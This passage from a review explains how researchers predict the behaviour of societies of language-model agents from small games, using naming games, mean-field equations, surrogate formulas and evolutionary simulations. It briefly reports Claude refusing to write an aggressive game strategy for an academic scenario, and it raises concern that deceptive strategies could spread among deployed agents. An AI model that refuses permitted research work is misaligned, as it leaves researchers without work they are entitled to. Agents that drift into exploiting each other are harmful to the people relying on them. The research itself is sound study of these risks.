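Some tests give steadier results. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (Saponara, Abels and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in two centipede games. Two players take turns, and on each turn a player either passes or ends the game by taking 75 per cent of a growing pot and leaving the rest to the other player. If nobody takes the pot, the players get nothing in one version and half each in the other. The prompt addressed the model either as a participant or as an expert predicting what a participant would do. Behaviour differed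 more between models than between games or prompts. But three models usually failed a comprehension test on the rules, so some of this stability may arise because models overlooked the difference between the two games.

A disposition that is stable across prompts can still change between releases. In the version with the equal split, GPT-5.1 always passed, but GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released less than six months later, took the pot from the third step on.

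Affonso found even larger shifts in cooperation games. Among OpenAI's small models, the cooperation rate fell from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. All four models faced the same kinds of opponents. Anthropic's larger Sonnet and Opus models cooperated about 30 percentage points more than its small Haiku models, but this comparison is less fair because the Haiku models also played against other language models, while the larger ones played only against fixed strategies.

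### From one game to another

A disposition that is stable in one game might not carry over to another. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Playing Repeated Games with Large Language Models*, using the prompt of rules, history and question that Affonso adopted. According to Teo's summary in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), they found that a capable model does well in self-interested games such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma but fails in coordination games such as the battle of the sexes.

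In the battle of the sexes, two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different events. Suppose each gets 3 from going together to their own favourite, 2 from going together to the other's, and nothing from going alone. Over many rounds they can take turns and average 2.5 each. If both insist on their own favourite, both get nothing. An agent can do fairly well in the prisoner's dilemma by pursuing its own payoff, but here it also needs a convention shared with its partner.

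Affonso found that models differed much less in coordination and competition than in cooperation. On scales from 0 to 1, the 25 models' coordination scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.85 and their competitiveness scores from 0.28 to 0.38. A developer would therefore learn little about which models cooperate from a test of competitive play. When models negotiated with each other over a sum, they demanded between 32 and 51 per cent of it, and their cooperation rates didn't predict how much they demanded.

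### Fixed reasoning depth

If cooperation rates don't carry over between games, something more basic might. Teo proposes reasoning depth, which researchers often measure with the beauty contest, a game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100 and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. A level-0 player picks without strategy and averages 50. A level-1 player expects this and picks two thirds of 50, or about 33. A level-2 player expects level-1 opponents and picks about 22, and so on towards zero. Teo claims that a language model retrieves a level for each category of game and keeps to it throughout.

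The evidence comes from six models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, all from one older family, Qwen 2.5. Guesses mostly fell as the models grew, which fits the idea that larger models reason more deeply. But the largest model always guessed 44.44, which is two thirds of two thirds of 100 and not a level on this ladder. The guesses also depended on how Teo compressed the model, so the trait is not very stable. The 3-billion-parameter model guessed about 0.9 when he stored each parameter in four bits and about 44.5 with eight bits.

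Teo also ran a public goods game for ten rounds. People's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round, while the average contributions of models of every size rose slightly. The 32-billion-parameter model contributed more when the game had no fixed end, but it rarely cut its contribution in an announced last round. Teo concludes that the models do not revise their beliefs as they play.

However, a flat line is weak evidence for that conclusion. When Teo told the largest model what the others had contributed on average, it gave 0.47 to 0.70 tokens more for each extra token in that average. Agents that respond this way can also produce a flat line. If each gives 4 tokens plus 0.6 times the others' average, agents that start at 10 tokens stay at 10. The claim also doesn't extend to the newer models in Affonso's data, such as Gemini 3 Pro, which defected abruptly in the last round. Teo accepts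 that more capable models may be able to reason backwards from the end of a game.

### Fitted preferences

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, tested whether preferences carry over instead. They had Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B play three games with one partner for one to five rounds. The partner was a script, and the prompt disclosed its rule. In each round the model chose a number of tokens from 0 to 10:

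- In the public goods game, the model contributed these tokens to a shared good.
- In the collective-risk dilemma, the players could lose part of what they kept if their joint contribution fell short of a threshold.
- In the common-pool resource game, the tokens were effort that the model spent on harvesting a shared stock.

The researchers assumed that a model values an outcome according to

$$U = \frac{w_m M - w_d D + w_e E}{10}, \qquad \text{where} \qquad M = (1 - a)X + aY.$$

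Here $X$ is the model's earnings, $Y$ is its partner's earnings, $D$ is the size of the gap between them, and $E$ is an environmental score that the game reports separately. The weights $w_m$, $w_d$ and $w_e$ represent concern about money, dislike of inequality and concern for the environment. Altruism, $a$, is the share of $w_m$ that applies to the partner's earnings.

Because a model may not choose the action with the highest expected utility, the researchers estimated its decision errors at the same time. In their main rule, the probability of an action is proportional to $e^{\beta q}$, where $q$ is its expected utility. With $\beta = 10$, an action worth 0.2 more than another is about seven times as likely. Other parameters allow for short-sighted planning, discounting of future rewards, a tendency to repeat the last move and random slips.

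They then used the unadjusted values from one game to predict choices in another, for 23 personas whose prompts set different priorities, such as equality or the environment. The benchmark was a nearly error-free planner with exactly the priorities in the prompt.

In most comparisons, the transferred values predicted the model's actual choice more often than the benchmark did. The modest exceptions were Qwen's choices in the common-pool resource game, and Muse's choices in the public goods game when the values came from the common-pool resource game. The transferred values also always gave the actual choices a higher probability, but this was easy to achieve because the benchmark treats almost any deviation as impossible. Their better ranked probability scores in every comparison are more impressive, because that measure gives credit for near misses.

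Predictions of the resulting payoffs were less reliable. Abels and colleagues compared the average effects of the predicted and actual choices on both players' earnings, inequality and the environment. Values from the collective-risk dilemma predicted these effects better than the benchmark for every model in both other games. Values from the common-pool resource game did worse than the benchmark for every model in the public goods game. The collective-risk dilemma may work better because it resembles both other games. Contributing has an immediate cost, as in the public goods game, and can prevent a shared loss, as in the common-pool resource game.

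*Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (Na, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also found that the direction of transfer mattered when language models simulated people. Profiles of human players from one type of game could improve a simulation of another type, but profiles transferred the opposite way made the simulation worse.

In the study by Abels and colleagues, payoffs come immediately from single choices, so the study doesn't test whether errors build up over many rounds in a society. The personas also explain much of the consistency. Agents prompted to value equality tend to do so in more than one game, but this doesn't establish that models without such prompts have preferences that distinguish them from one another, and three models are too few to settle that question.

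The results without personas are less encouraging. The researchers also gave each model fifteen simpler tests, such as dividing money between itself and someone else. All three models valued the other person's earnings about as much as their own in these tests, but gave their partner's earnings almost no weight in all three games. A developer who relied on the simple tests would have expected the agents to be much more generous than they were in the games.

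### What unstable measures do to a correlation

Suppose that researchers measure many models in a small game, run a society of each, and correlate the two results. Unstable measurements will weaken the correlation even if the underlying relationship is strong. The reliability of a measure, $R$, is the share of its variance across models that comes from real differences between them and not from error. If the errors are random and unrelated to each other,

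$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_{\text{game}} \times R_{\text{society}}}.$$

Random errors in the two measures increase their standard deviations but leave their covariance unchanged. The correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the standard deviations, so these errors shrink it, an effect statisticians call attenuation.

Say that the models' true cooperation rates have a standard deviation of 20 points, and that the choice of wording, language and stakes adds an error with a standard deviation of 15. The reliability of the game is then 400 / (400 + 225), or 0.64. Let the reliability of the society's outcome be 0.81, because two runs with the same model don't end identically. If the true correlation is 0.70, the researchers will observe

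$$0.70 \times \sqrt{0.64 \times 0.81} = 0.70 \times 0.72 \approx 0.50.$$

The game will seem to explain a quarter of the variation among societies, although it actually explains about half. Averaging each model's rate over four independently chosen prompts would cut the error variance from 225 to about 56, raising the game's reliability to 0.88 and the expected correlation to 0.59. Running the same prompt four times as often wouldn't help, because the error in this example comes from the choice of prompt.

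Reliability also depends on how much the models differ. The coordination scores in Affonso's data have a standard deviation of only 4 or 5 points. If measurement error had a standard deviation of 3 points, the scores' reliability would be a little over one half. With the same measurement error, cooperation rates that had a standard deviation of 20 points would have a reliability of 0.98. A trait on which models score alike is therefore a poor candidate for predicting differences between their societies.

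Measurement errors in the small game and the society can also be correlated. If both describe payoffs as penalties, a model that misreads them in one may misread them in the other, which can make the observed correlation too high. Dividing that correlation by 0.72 to correct for attenuation would inflate it further.

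## Calculating population outcomes from measured responses

If researchers know an agent's full response rule, they can calculate what a group of such agents will do, as in the example of the reciprocators and coin-flippers. They then don't have to rely on correlations between a model's score in a small game and its society's outcome. The most complete such calculation for real language models is for a game in which the agents only have to agree on a word.

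### The naming game

In the naming game, a program repeatedly picks two agents at random from a population and asks each to choose a word from the same short list. In the version described here, both gain 100 points if they choose the same word, and both lose 50 if they don't. The reward is the same whichever word they match on, and agents get nothing extra for agreement across the whole population.

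Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran this game with four models from 2023 and 2024. The prompt describes a two-player game and asks the model what Player 1 should choose. It lists both players' words and the payoffs from Player 1's last five meetings, but it doesn't mention a population or that partners change. The program shuffles the order of the words in every prompt, so a habit of picking the first option cannot favour any particular word.

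Populations of 24 agents soon agreed on one word, even when they had ten letters to choose from. The researchers then offered only the letters Q and M. They compared the first choices of agents with an empty memory, over 5,000 or 10,000 trials per model, with the letter on which whole populations settled:

| Model | First choices for M | Populations that settled on M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 of 40 |
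| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 |

None of the models showed a statistically significant preference at the first choice, so a forecast based on that choice would be that each letter wins in about half of the populations. Populations of the three Llama models instead settled on M almost every time. Claude's populations split 26 to 14, which is weaker evidence against the forecast, since a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 8 per cent of the time.

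Flint Ashery and colleagues traced Llama 3.1's bias towards the letter M to the third meeting. After one successful meeting, an agent repeated its letter 99.4 per cent of the time, and after one failure it switched to its partner's letter 97.3 per cent of the time. Overall, choices in the second meeting were still evenly split. But agents that had failed twice, switching letters in between, favoured M. They switched to M 84.8 per cent of the time if they had just played Q and met M, but switched to Q only 45.1 per cent of the time if they had just played M and met Q. Over the eight most likely memories, M's share of choices in the third meeting was 56.3 per cent. Agents were then more likely to meet partners who said M, which increased its lead.

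### A table of every memory

The same three researchers and Romualdo Pastor-Satorras went on to measure the whole response rule. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, used two words and a memory of five meetings, which keeps the number of possible memories small. Each meeting can go four ways, because the agent and its partner each say one of two words. An agent that has had $h$ meetings therefore has one of $4^h$ possible memories, and the total is

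$$1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1{,}024 = 1{,}365.$$

For each memory, the researchers gave the model the corresponding prompt and read off the probabilities of the two words. A language model computes a score for every piece of text that could come next. The prompt fixes the format of the answer, so the chosen word always appears at a known position. The researchers kept only the scores $w_1$ and $w_2$ of the two permitted words at that position and converted them into probabilities:

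$$P(\text{word 1}) = \frac{e^{w_1/T}}{e^{w_1/T} + e^{w_2/T}}.$$

The temperature $T$ controls how random the choice is. At $T = 0.5$, the value used here, a word whose score is one unit higher than another's is about seven times as likely to be chosen.

Once the table is complete, the simulation can run without the language model. When two agents meet, the program looks up each agent's memory in the table, draws a word with the listed probability, adds the meeting to both memories and deletes the oldest entry if a memory is full. This takes little enough computation to simulate populations of ten thousand agents.

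Flint and colleagues checked the table in two ways. For Microsoft's Phi-4 with a memory of three meetings, they compared each of 64 table entries with 1,000 freely generated answers. Four entries differed significantly at the 5 per cent level, about as many as chance would produce. They also ran live populations, calling the model for every choice, and these closely matched the simulated ones at several population sizes. The live runs covered only three of the 44 combinations of model and word pair. The table should also work for the others, because the agents' only information is the memory that the table lists.

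### First choices and group results

The main experiment covered GPT-4o, Phi-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen's QwQ-32B, with eleven word pairs such as *her* and *his* or *short* and *tall*. The researchers chose pairs that earlier work had found sensitive to bias. Every population had 24 agents, all using the same model's table, and the researchers ran each combination of model and word pair 1,000 times. A run ended in consensus when at least 98 per cent of recent meetings were matches.

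The group result could depart from the first choice in three ways, each of which occurred in both Llama and GPT-4o:

- Amplification: agents leaned towards *Mexican* over *American* at the start, and the populations settled on *Mexican* more often than that lean implied.
- Bias from neutrality: agents had no initial preference between *White* and *African*, but the populations favoured *African*.
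- Reversal: agents leaned towards *straight* over *gay*, but the populations favoured *gay*.

The four models made nearly identical first choices between *her* and *his*, but populations of Qwen and Phi-4 favoured *her*, while populations of GPT-4o and Llama favoured *his*.

Flint and colleagues also compared the results with a standard theoretical model that needs only one number per language model. Its agents collect the words they have heard, and an agent that knows both words picks one of them with a fixed probability, whatever happened in earlier meetings. The theoretical model in effect forecasts from an average rate. Phi-4's results came closest to this forecast but still diverged strongly from it for five of the eleven pairs.

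Larger populations favoured the same word more consistently, until every run that reached consensus chose it. For GPT-4o and the pair *White* and *African*, the share of runs ending in *African* rose from 0.626 to 0.720, 0.981 and then 1.00 over four increasing population sizes. The outcome for *short* and *tall* was certain with only two Llama agents, while Qwen populations choosing between *Black* and *White* remained somewhat unpredictable up to about 10,000 agents. Llama's reversal from *straight* to *gay* appeared only in populations of six or more, so a test with two or four agents would have led to the wrong prediction for larger populations.

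The first choice predicts so little because it is one of 1,365 entries in the table, and each agent uses it only once. The full table gives the probability of each group outcome at any population size.

### The mean-field equation

Simulations show which word wins but not why large populations are so predictable. For this, Flint and colleagues wrote a mean-field equation, which treats the population as infinitely large and so removes chance:

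$$\frac{dx_k}{dt} = \sum_{i,j} P_k(i,j)\,x_i\,x_j \;-\; x_k.$$

Here $x_k$ is the share of agents whose memory is $k$, for example "five matches on *her*". The left side is the rate at which this share changes, where one unit of time is one meeting per agent.

The term $-x_k$ counts departures from memory $k$. Every meeting rewrites an agent's memory, so agents leave memory $k$ in proportion to how many have it. The sum over all pairs of memories $i$ and $j$ counts arrivals. A randomly chosen agent has memory $i$ and meets a partner with memory $j$ with probability $x_i x_j$, and $P_k(i,j)$ is the probability that this agent has memory $k$ after the meeting. If an agent with five matches on *her* in memory adds a sixth, its memory stays the same, and it counts as both a departure and an arrival.

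The values of $P_k(i,j)$ come directly from the table. Suppose an agent with memory $i$ says *her* with probability $q_i$ and its partner does so with probability $q_j$. The probability that both say *her* is $q_i q_j$, that only the agent does is $q_i(1-q_j)$, that only the partner does is $(1-q_i)q_j$, and that neither does is $(1-q_i)(1-q_j)$. Each outcome leads to exactly one new memory.

The population stops changing at a fixed point, where arrivals equal departures for every memory. With 1,365 memories this takes a computer, but agents that remember just one meeting have only four memories after their first choice. Llama 3.1's measured probabilities of choosing M are then:

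| Agent's last word | Partner's last word | Probability of M |
|---|---|---|
| M | M | 0.990 |
| Q | M | 0.951 |
| M | Q | 0.005 |
| Q | Q | 0.003 |

Let $m$ be the share of agents that say M. Since partners are random, both say M in a share $m^2$ of meetings, both say Q in a share $(1-m)^2$, and each of the two mismatches has a share $m(1-m)$. At a fixed point,

$$m = 0.990m^2 + (0.951 + 0.005)\,m(1-m) + 0.003(1-m)^2.$$

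The only solution between 0 and 1 is about 0.06, so these agents would end up saying Q about 94 per cent of the time. A small difference in how they react to failure causes this. Agents that fail with M almost always switch to Q, while those that fail with Q stay with it about 5 per cent of the time. But with a memory of five meetings, Llama 3.1 populations settled on M in all 40 runs. Flint Ashery and colleagues also warn that forecasting from the second meeting's probabilities would give the wrong letter. A response rule that covers a shorter memory than the agents have can therefore be as misleading as their first choice.

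With the full table, the fixed points are nearly always the two states of complete consensus, in which every agent's memory contains only matches on the same word. Flint and colleagues then examined what happens if a few agents deviate. A small deviation eventually changes in proportion to $e^{\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue, so it dies out if $\lambda$ is negative and grows if $\lambda$ is positive.

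| Model and words | $\lambda$ at consensus on first word | $\lambda$ at consensus on second word | Result in large populations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, *White* / *African* | −0.62 | −0.92 | always *African* |
| Llama 3.1, *White* / *African* | +0.43 | −0.45 | always *African* |
| Llama 3.1, *less* / *more* | +0.21 | +0.17 | consensus often fails |

If a Llama population agreed on *White*, a small number of dissenters would grow by about half with each meeting per agent, until the consensus broke down. Neither *less* nor *more* is stable as a consensus, which explains why large Llama populations often kept using both.

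A GPT-4o population would stay with either *White* or *African* once it had agreed on one, so the winner depends on where the population starts. As in the stag hunt, a tipping point separates the two outcomes. All agents start with an empty memory, and a very large population always moves from there to *African*. In a small population, a few chance matches on *White* can carry the group past the tipping point, so the outcome becomes more certain as the population grows.

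Live populations show the same contrast between stable and unstable consensus. Flint Ashery and colleagues started every agent with a memory of five matches on the same letter. Llama 3.1 populations that started on Q moved to M on their own. Moving a population of 24 from M to Q took ten agents that always said Q. Claude 3.5 Sonnet populations could hold either consensus, and five agents that always said the other letter were enough to overturn it in either direction.

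The table grows very quickly with the length of memory and the number of words. With ten meetings instead of five it would have about 1.4 million entries, and with ten words and five meetings about 10 billion. The method could be applied to a prisoner's dilemma with random partners, where each meeting also has four possible results, but the 80-round histories that Liu and colleagues used would make the table too large. The naming game is also an easy case. Partners always earn the same amount, nobody gains by exploiting others, and there is no shared resource to run out, so success here doesn't show that the method can forecast inequality or collapse.

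### Replacing agents with formulas

In larger simulations, a researcher can fit a formula to a sample of a model's decisions instead of recording its response to every possible memory. This formula, called a surrogate, then replaces the language model in every agent. Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, did this for eight published simulations, mostly using decisions from DeepSeek's models. Each surrogate had between two and twelve parameters, and the model calls for the whole study cost a few dollars. Itkin fitted the surrogates only to individual decisions, not to the societies' outcomes, so those outcomes are a fair test of the surrogates' predictions.

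One target was EconAgent, a simulated economy in which households decide each month whether to work and how much to spend. The EconAgent paper reported two patterns known from real economies: Okun's law, which links unemployment to output, and the Phillips curve, which links unemployment to inflation. Itkin found that agents that decide whether to work by coin flip also reproduce Okun's law, with a correlation of −0.998 compared with the published −0.918. Output in this simulation depends almost entirely on how many agents work, so the pattern is not evidence of how the model behaves.

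The Phillips curve does depend on behaviour. The published correlation between unemployment and inflation was −0.62. When the prompt asked DeepSeek to reason before deciding, surrogates fitted to its decisions gave −0.73 or −0.66, depending on the wording. When the prompt did not, they gave −0.43 or +0.04. Surrogates fitted to other DeepSeek models gave −0.78 and −0.84 with a reasoning prompt. The surrogates mostly reproduced the direction of the relationship, but its strength changed with the model and the prompt.

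Itkin's main claim is that whether one average agent can represent the population depends on what the agents perceive. If all households see the same inflation rate, the error from using an average agent comes only from chance, and it halves when the population quadruples. If each community sees its own version of the news, its members misjudge the situation in the same direction, so their errors don't cancel however many members there are, although adding more communities reduces the error. If agents respond to their neighbours, the error depends on the network of contacts.

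To test this, Itkin gave populations of surrogates a signal common to everyone, private to each agent or shared within communities. All five predictions held for decisions about spending. Two failed for decisions about work, where the error with private signals stayed at 0.018 however large the population became.

The cause was a curved response. Suppose that agents work with probability 0.50 if they believe inflation is 2 per cent, 0.90 if they believe it is 4 per cent and 0.95 if they believe it is 6 per cent. If half the agents believe 2 per cent and half believe 6 per cent, about 72 per cent of them work. But their average belief is 4 per cent, and applying the formula to that average gives 90 per cent. Adding agents doesn't close this gap. The populations in this test also consisted of surrogates, so the test shows when averaging works, not how closely a surrogate matches a live language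 model.

The response can also change with the size of the group. Itkin re-examined a game by De Marzo, Castellano and García in which agents see everybody's opinion and tend to adopt the majority's. If $m$ is the majority's share minus the minority's, the expected value in the next round is

$$m' = \tanh(\beta m),$$

where $\beta$ measures how strongly the model follows the majority. For small leads this is roughly $\beta m$, so with $\beta = 1.9$ a lead of 10 percentage points grows to almost 19, while with $\beta = 0.8$ it shrinks to 8. A group can reach a lasting consensus only if $\beta$ is above 1. GPT-4o's $\beta$ fell as the list of opinions grew longer, and Itkin estimated that it would drop below 1 at about 900 agents. When the prompt included a count of the opinions, the decline disappeared, so GPT-4o's difficulty lay in reading a narrow majority from a long list. A response measured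 with ten opinions on the list would have given the wrong forecast for a thousand.

For the virtual town of Smallville, the problem was missing information about who knew whom. In the original simulation, an invitation to a party reached 13 of the 25 agents. With the surrogates, it reached an average of 11.4 agents if each agent had about six acquaintances, but that average ranged from 7 to 19 as Itkin varied the number of acquaintances from four to ten.

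The TwinMarket paper reports that its simulated stock market, like real markets, had large price swings more often than a bell curve predicts. Itkin's surrogate traders followed trends and copied their peers as expected, but in a minimal market they produced almost no excess of large swings. The swings appeared when Itkin increased how strongly each trade moves the price. The method is limited here because this is a setting of the market, which questioning the traders cannot reveal.

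Most of the decisions in Itkin's single-author preprint come from different models than the original simulations used. Its matches with the published results are therefore evidence about mechanisms and trends, not accurate reproductions.

### Whether information still arrives

Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Predicting the Scale Limits of Social Mechanisms in Agent Societies*, separate what agents do with information from how often it reaches them. Their formula for the total effect of a social mechanism, such as gossip, in a population of size $N$ is

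$$E(N) = \sum_j q_j(N)\,\Delta_j(N) + \text{interactions}.$$

Each $j$ is a route by which information can affect a decision. The exposure $q_j$ is the share of decisions the information reaches by that route, and the response $\Delta_j$ is how much it changes behaviour in those decisions. Researchers can often work out the exposure from the simulation's code, and can measure the response by testing single decisions.

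In one simulation with rule-based agents, each victim of selfish behaviour told four random others. As the population grew a hundredfold, the share of decisions in which the agent had heard gossip about its partner (exposure) fell from 0.75 to 0.013, and the effect of gossip on behaviour shrank from −0.387 to −0.007. Dividing effect by exposure gives about −0.5 at both population sizes, so the agents' response to gossip had hardly changed. When a public record replaced the private messages, exposure stayed near 0.93 and the effect near −0.48 at every size.

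Gossip should stop working at a population size proportional to the number of agents who hear each report multiplied by how long they remember it. Simulations in which agents could store unlimited reports confirmed this. The prediction failed in an earlier design in which agents could store only twenty reports, possibly because new reports pushed out old ones.

Wu and Xiao then measured the responses of six language models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In each trial, a model decided whether to give part of its money to a partner. In the main model they tested, a single report that the partner had earlier kept everything reduced giving from 100 per cent to zero, while a similar report about somebody else had no detectable effect.

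When the prompt gave only the number of people who had complained, the researchers detected no added effect of the stated population size. When it also gave the percentage, responses from both model families tested with this wording depended on population size, so three complaints would carry less weight in a population of 1,000 than in one of 40. A designer could therefore alter how a simulated society's behavior changes as it grows by rewriting one sentence of the prompt.

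The researchers also multiplied exposure by response to predict the total effect in a society of language models with one scripted defector. Gossip led to ten acts of punishment with 8 agents but did not affect any of 945 decisions with 64. The prediction matched the total effect exactly at both sizes, except in the final round. The match at 64 agents is weak evidence for the method because there was no effect to explain.

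Other forecasts were less accurate. In an independently published model, the mechanism failed at a population 2 to 2.5 times as large as predicted. Measured responses can also go out of date. One model's rate of giving without information rose from about 60 to 93 per cent within days, although its name in the interface stayed the same. The direction of its response to reports about the partner was more stable, so forecasts of whether gossip helps or hurts may last longer than forecasts of the level of giving.

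### Mixed groups

When different models share a society, one model's response rule is not enough to forecast the outcome. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied which model prevails in a mixed naming game. A typical population had eight agents each from a large, a medium and a small model of the same family. Each model had its own word, a meaningless five-letter string, and each agent began with twenty copies of its model's word in memory. In each meeting, one agent said a word and the other added it to its memory. The prompt did not mention rewards or a goal of agreement.

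In all seven model families that Minegishi and colleagues tested, including GPT-5, Claude 5 and Gemma 4, the population most often adopted the strongest model's word. The researchers judged strength by size, or by benchmark scores where developers do not publish sizes. In groups of twelve agents running a larger model and twelve running a smaller one, the larger model's word won 67 per cent of runs for GPT-5 and Gemma 4, 81 per cent for Claude 5 and 83 per cent for Qwen 3.5. When the researchers mixed three similarly sized models from different families, the models' words won 39, 36 and 25 per cent of runs, fairly close to an even split.

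They explain this by giving each model a weight $w$ for how strongly it pulls the group towards its word. If $x$ is the share of choices that go to the first of two words, their equation reduces to

$$\frac{dx}{d\tau} = x(1-x)\,[\,w_1 x - w_2(1-x)\,],$$

where one unit of $\tau$ is roughly the time in which agents replace their whole memory. The first word gains ground whenever $w_1 x$ exceeds $w_2(1-x)$. The estimated weights were 3.44 for the largest Gemma 4 model and 2.52 for the smallest. With these values the tipping point is at 42 per cent, so the larger model's word would win from an even start if chance played no part. Since it won only about two thirds of the two-model runs for this family, chance still mattered a good deal in groups of 24.

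Minegishi and colleagues estimated the weights from the group runs, so their equation describes these groups but does not yet predict their outcomes from individual behaviour. They interpret a large weight as a tendency to exaggerate the majority in an agent's memory, for example by saying a word 80 per cent of the time when it makes up 60 per cent of the entries. Researchers could measure that tendency in single agents and use it to predict the winner in a mixed group before running the group.

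## Evolutionary simulations built from models' strategies

The calculations described so far predict what a fixed population of agents will do. But people who use AI agents can switch models or change the agents' instructions, and they will probably copy whatever seems to work for others. Evolutionary simulations forecast which dispositions would spread under this kind of selection. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) explains that if deceptive strategies keep beating cooperative ones, deployed agents might drift towards exploiting each other, whatever their original objectives were.

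### From written strategies to a forecast

Researchers ask a language model to write a complete strategy for a repeated game, and a model then turns the text into a program. The programs play each other, and the researchers record the average payoffs in a table. They then apply a rule of imitation or reproduction, which makes the more successful strategies more common in the population.

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, give two reasons for collecting strategies instead of single moves. Earlier research had found that models choosing one move at a time often miss simple patterns, such as an opponent who copies them. People can also inspect a program before they deploy it. The table below, from their study, shows the average points per round that ChatGPT-4o's strategies scored in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1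 and 0.

| | Against aggressive | Against cooperative |
|---|---|---|
| **Aggressive** | 1.81 | 2.09 |
| **Cooperative** | 1.55 | 3.00 |

The replicator equation turns such a table into a forecast:

$$\dot{x}_k = x_k\left[(A\mathbf{x})_k - \mathbf{x}^{T}A\mathbf{x}\right].$$

Here $x_k$ is the share of the population that uses strategy $k$, and $\dot{x}_k$ is its rate of change. $A$ is the payoff table and $\mathbf{x}$ is the list of all shares. The term $(A\mathbf{x})_k$ is the average payoff of strategy $k$ against a random opponent, and $\mathbf{x}^{T}A\mathbf{x}$ is the population's average payoff. A strategy spreads if it earns more than the population's average and declines if it earns less. *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (2026) explains that imitation can produce this pattern. Each agent compares payoffs with a random other agent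 and, if the other earned more, switches to the other's strategy at a rate proportional to the difference.

With ChatGPT-4o's two strategies, let $x$ be the share of cooperative agents. They earn $3.00x + 1.55(1-x)$, and aggressive agents earn $2.09x + 1.81(1-x)$. The replicator equation becomes

$$\dot{x} = x(1-x)(1.17x - 0.26),$$

so there is a tipping point at $0.26/1.17$, or about 22 per cent. If 30 per cent of agents start out cooperative, they earn 1.99 points per round and aggressive agents earn 1.89, so cooperation spreads until it takes over. If only 15 per cent do, they earn 1.77 and aggressive agents earn 1.85, so cooperation dies out. The same calculation for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's strategies puts the tipping point at about 9 per cent. Claude's cooperative strategies could therefore take over from a much smaller start.

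The replicator equation assumes an infinitely large population. For finite populations, researchers often use the Moran process. In each step, all agents play each other, and the program picks one to copy with a probability proportional to its payoff. The copy then replaces an agent chosen at random. *Discrete Event Population Updates* (2026) notes that the two methods agree as the population becomes very large. In a small population, a less successful strategy can take over by chance.

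### Aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies

Willis and colleagues asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both released in 2024, for aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies. They used three styles of prompt:

- The default prompt described the game in the language of game theory.
- The refine prompt also had the model criticise its strategy and rewrite it.
- The prose prompt described a real-world situation, such as a negotiation over trade protocols, and had the model adapt its plan to the game afterwards.

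They collected 25 strategies for each combination of model, prompt and attitude, and had ChatGPT-4o code all of them. Claude often refused to write an aggressive strategy for a scenario about academics sharing their findings, so the researchers moved the scenario to commercial engineering. Matches lasted 1,000 rounds, and in those with noise, each move had a 10 per cent chance of turning into its opposite.

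Both models' neutral strategies cooperated with each other almost all the time, much like their cooperative strategies. Neutral and cooperative strategies alike usually began by cooperating and then followed something close to tit-for-tat. Willis and colleagues suggest that the models may be biased towards cooperation even when a prompt asks for neutrality, or may not distinguish between neutral and cooperative attitudes in this game.

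Each evolutionary simulation had twelve agents. Each agent had one of three attitudes and drew a random strategy with that attitude for every match. The population started with either four agents of each attitude or eight aggressive agents and two of each of the other types. A run ended when all agents had the same attitude. The table shows the percentage of runs that ended with an entirely aggressive population, based on 100 runs per condition. The last row gives the percentage expected if payoffs made no difference.

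| Model and prompt | Balanced start | Balanced start, noise | Mostly aggressive start | Mostly aggressive start, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, default | 14 | 16 | 66 | 59 |
| ChatGPT-4o, refine | 19 | 28 | 49 | 63 |
| ChatGPT-4o, prose | 13 | 23 | 35 | 60 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, default | 4 | 15 | 36 | 41 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refine | 16 | 37 | 50 | 60 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prose | 14 | 17 | 41 | 61 |
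| Chance alone | 33 | 33 | 67 | 67 |

Selection worked against aggression in almost every condition. When populations started balanced and there was no noise, Claude's ended cooperative or neutral in 84 to 96 per cent of runs, and ChatGPT's in 81 to 87 per cent.

The main exception is ChatGPT-4o with the default prompt and a mostly aggressive start, where aggression won about as often as chance would predict. This starting population, with four non-aggressive agents out of twelve (33 per cent), is almost exactly at the tipping point, since all three attitudes earn about 1.94 points per round under the payoff table. The tipping point for an infinite population is lower, at 22 per cent. It is higher here because no agent plays itself, so each non-aggressive agent meets only three others like it, while each aggressive agent meets all four.

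Noise raised the share of aggressive outcomes in 11 of the 12 comparisons. Willis and colleagues suggest that noise hides aggression, because an opponent cannot tell a deliberate defection from a slip. But even with noise, aggressive strategies earned less than the others against every type of opponent. Noise mainly brought the payoffs closer together, which gave chance more influence on the outcome. With the refine prompt and noise, all of Claude's attitudes earned between 1.95 and 2.24 points against every opponent. Under the same conditions, 37 per cent of runs from a balanced start ended in aggression, 34 per cent in cooperation and 29 per cent in neutrality.

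### The same test on newer models

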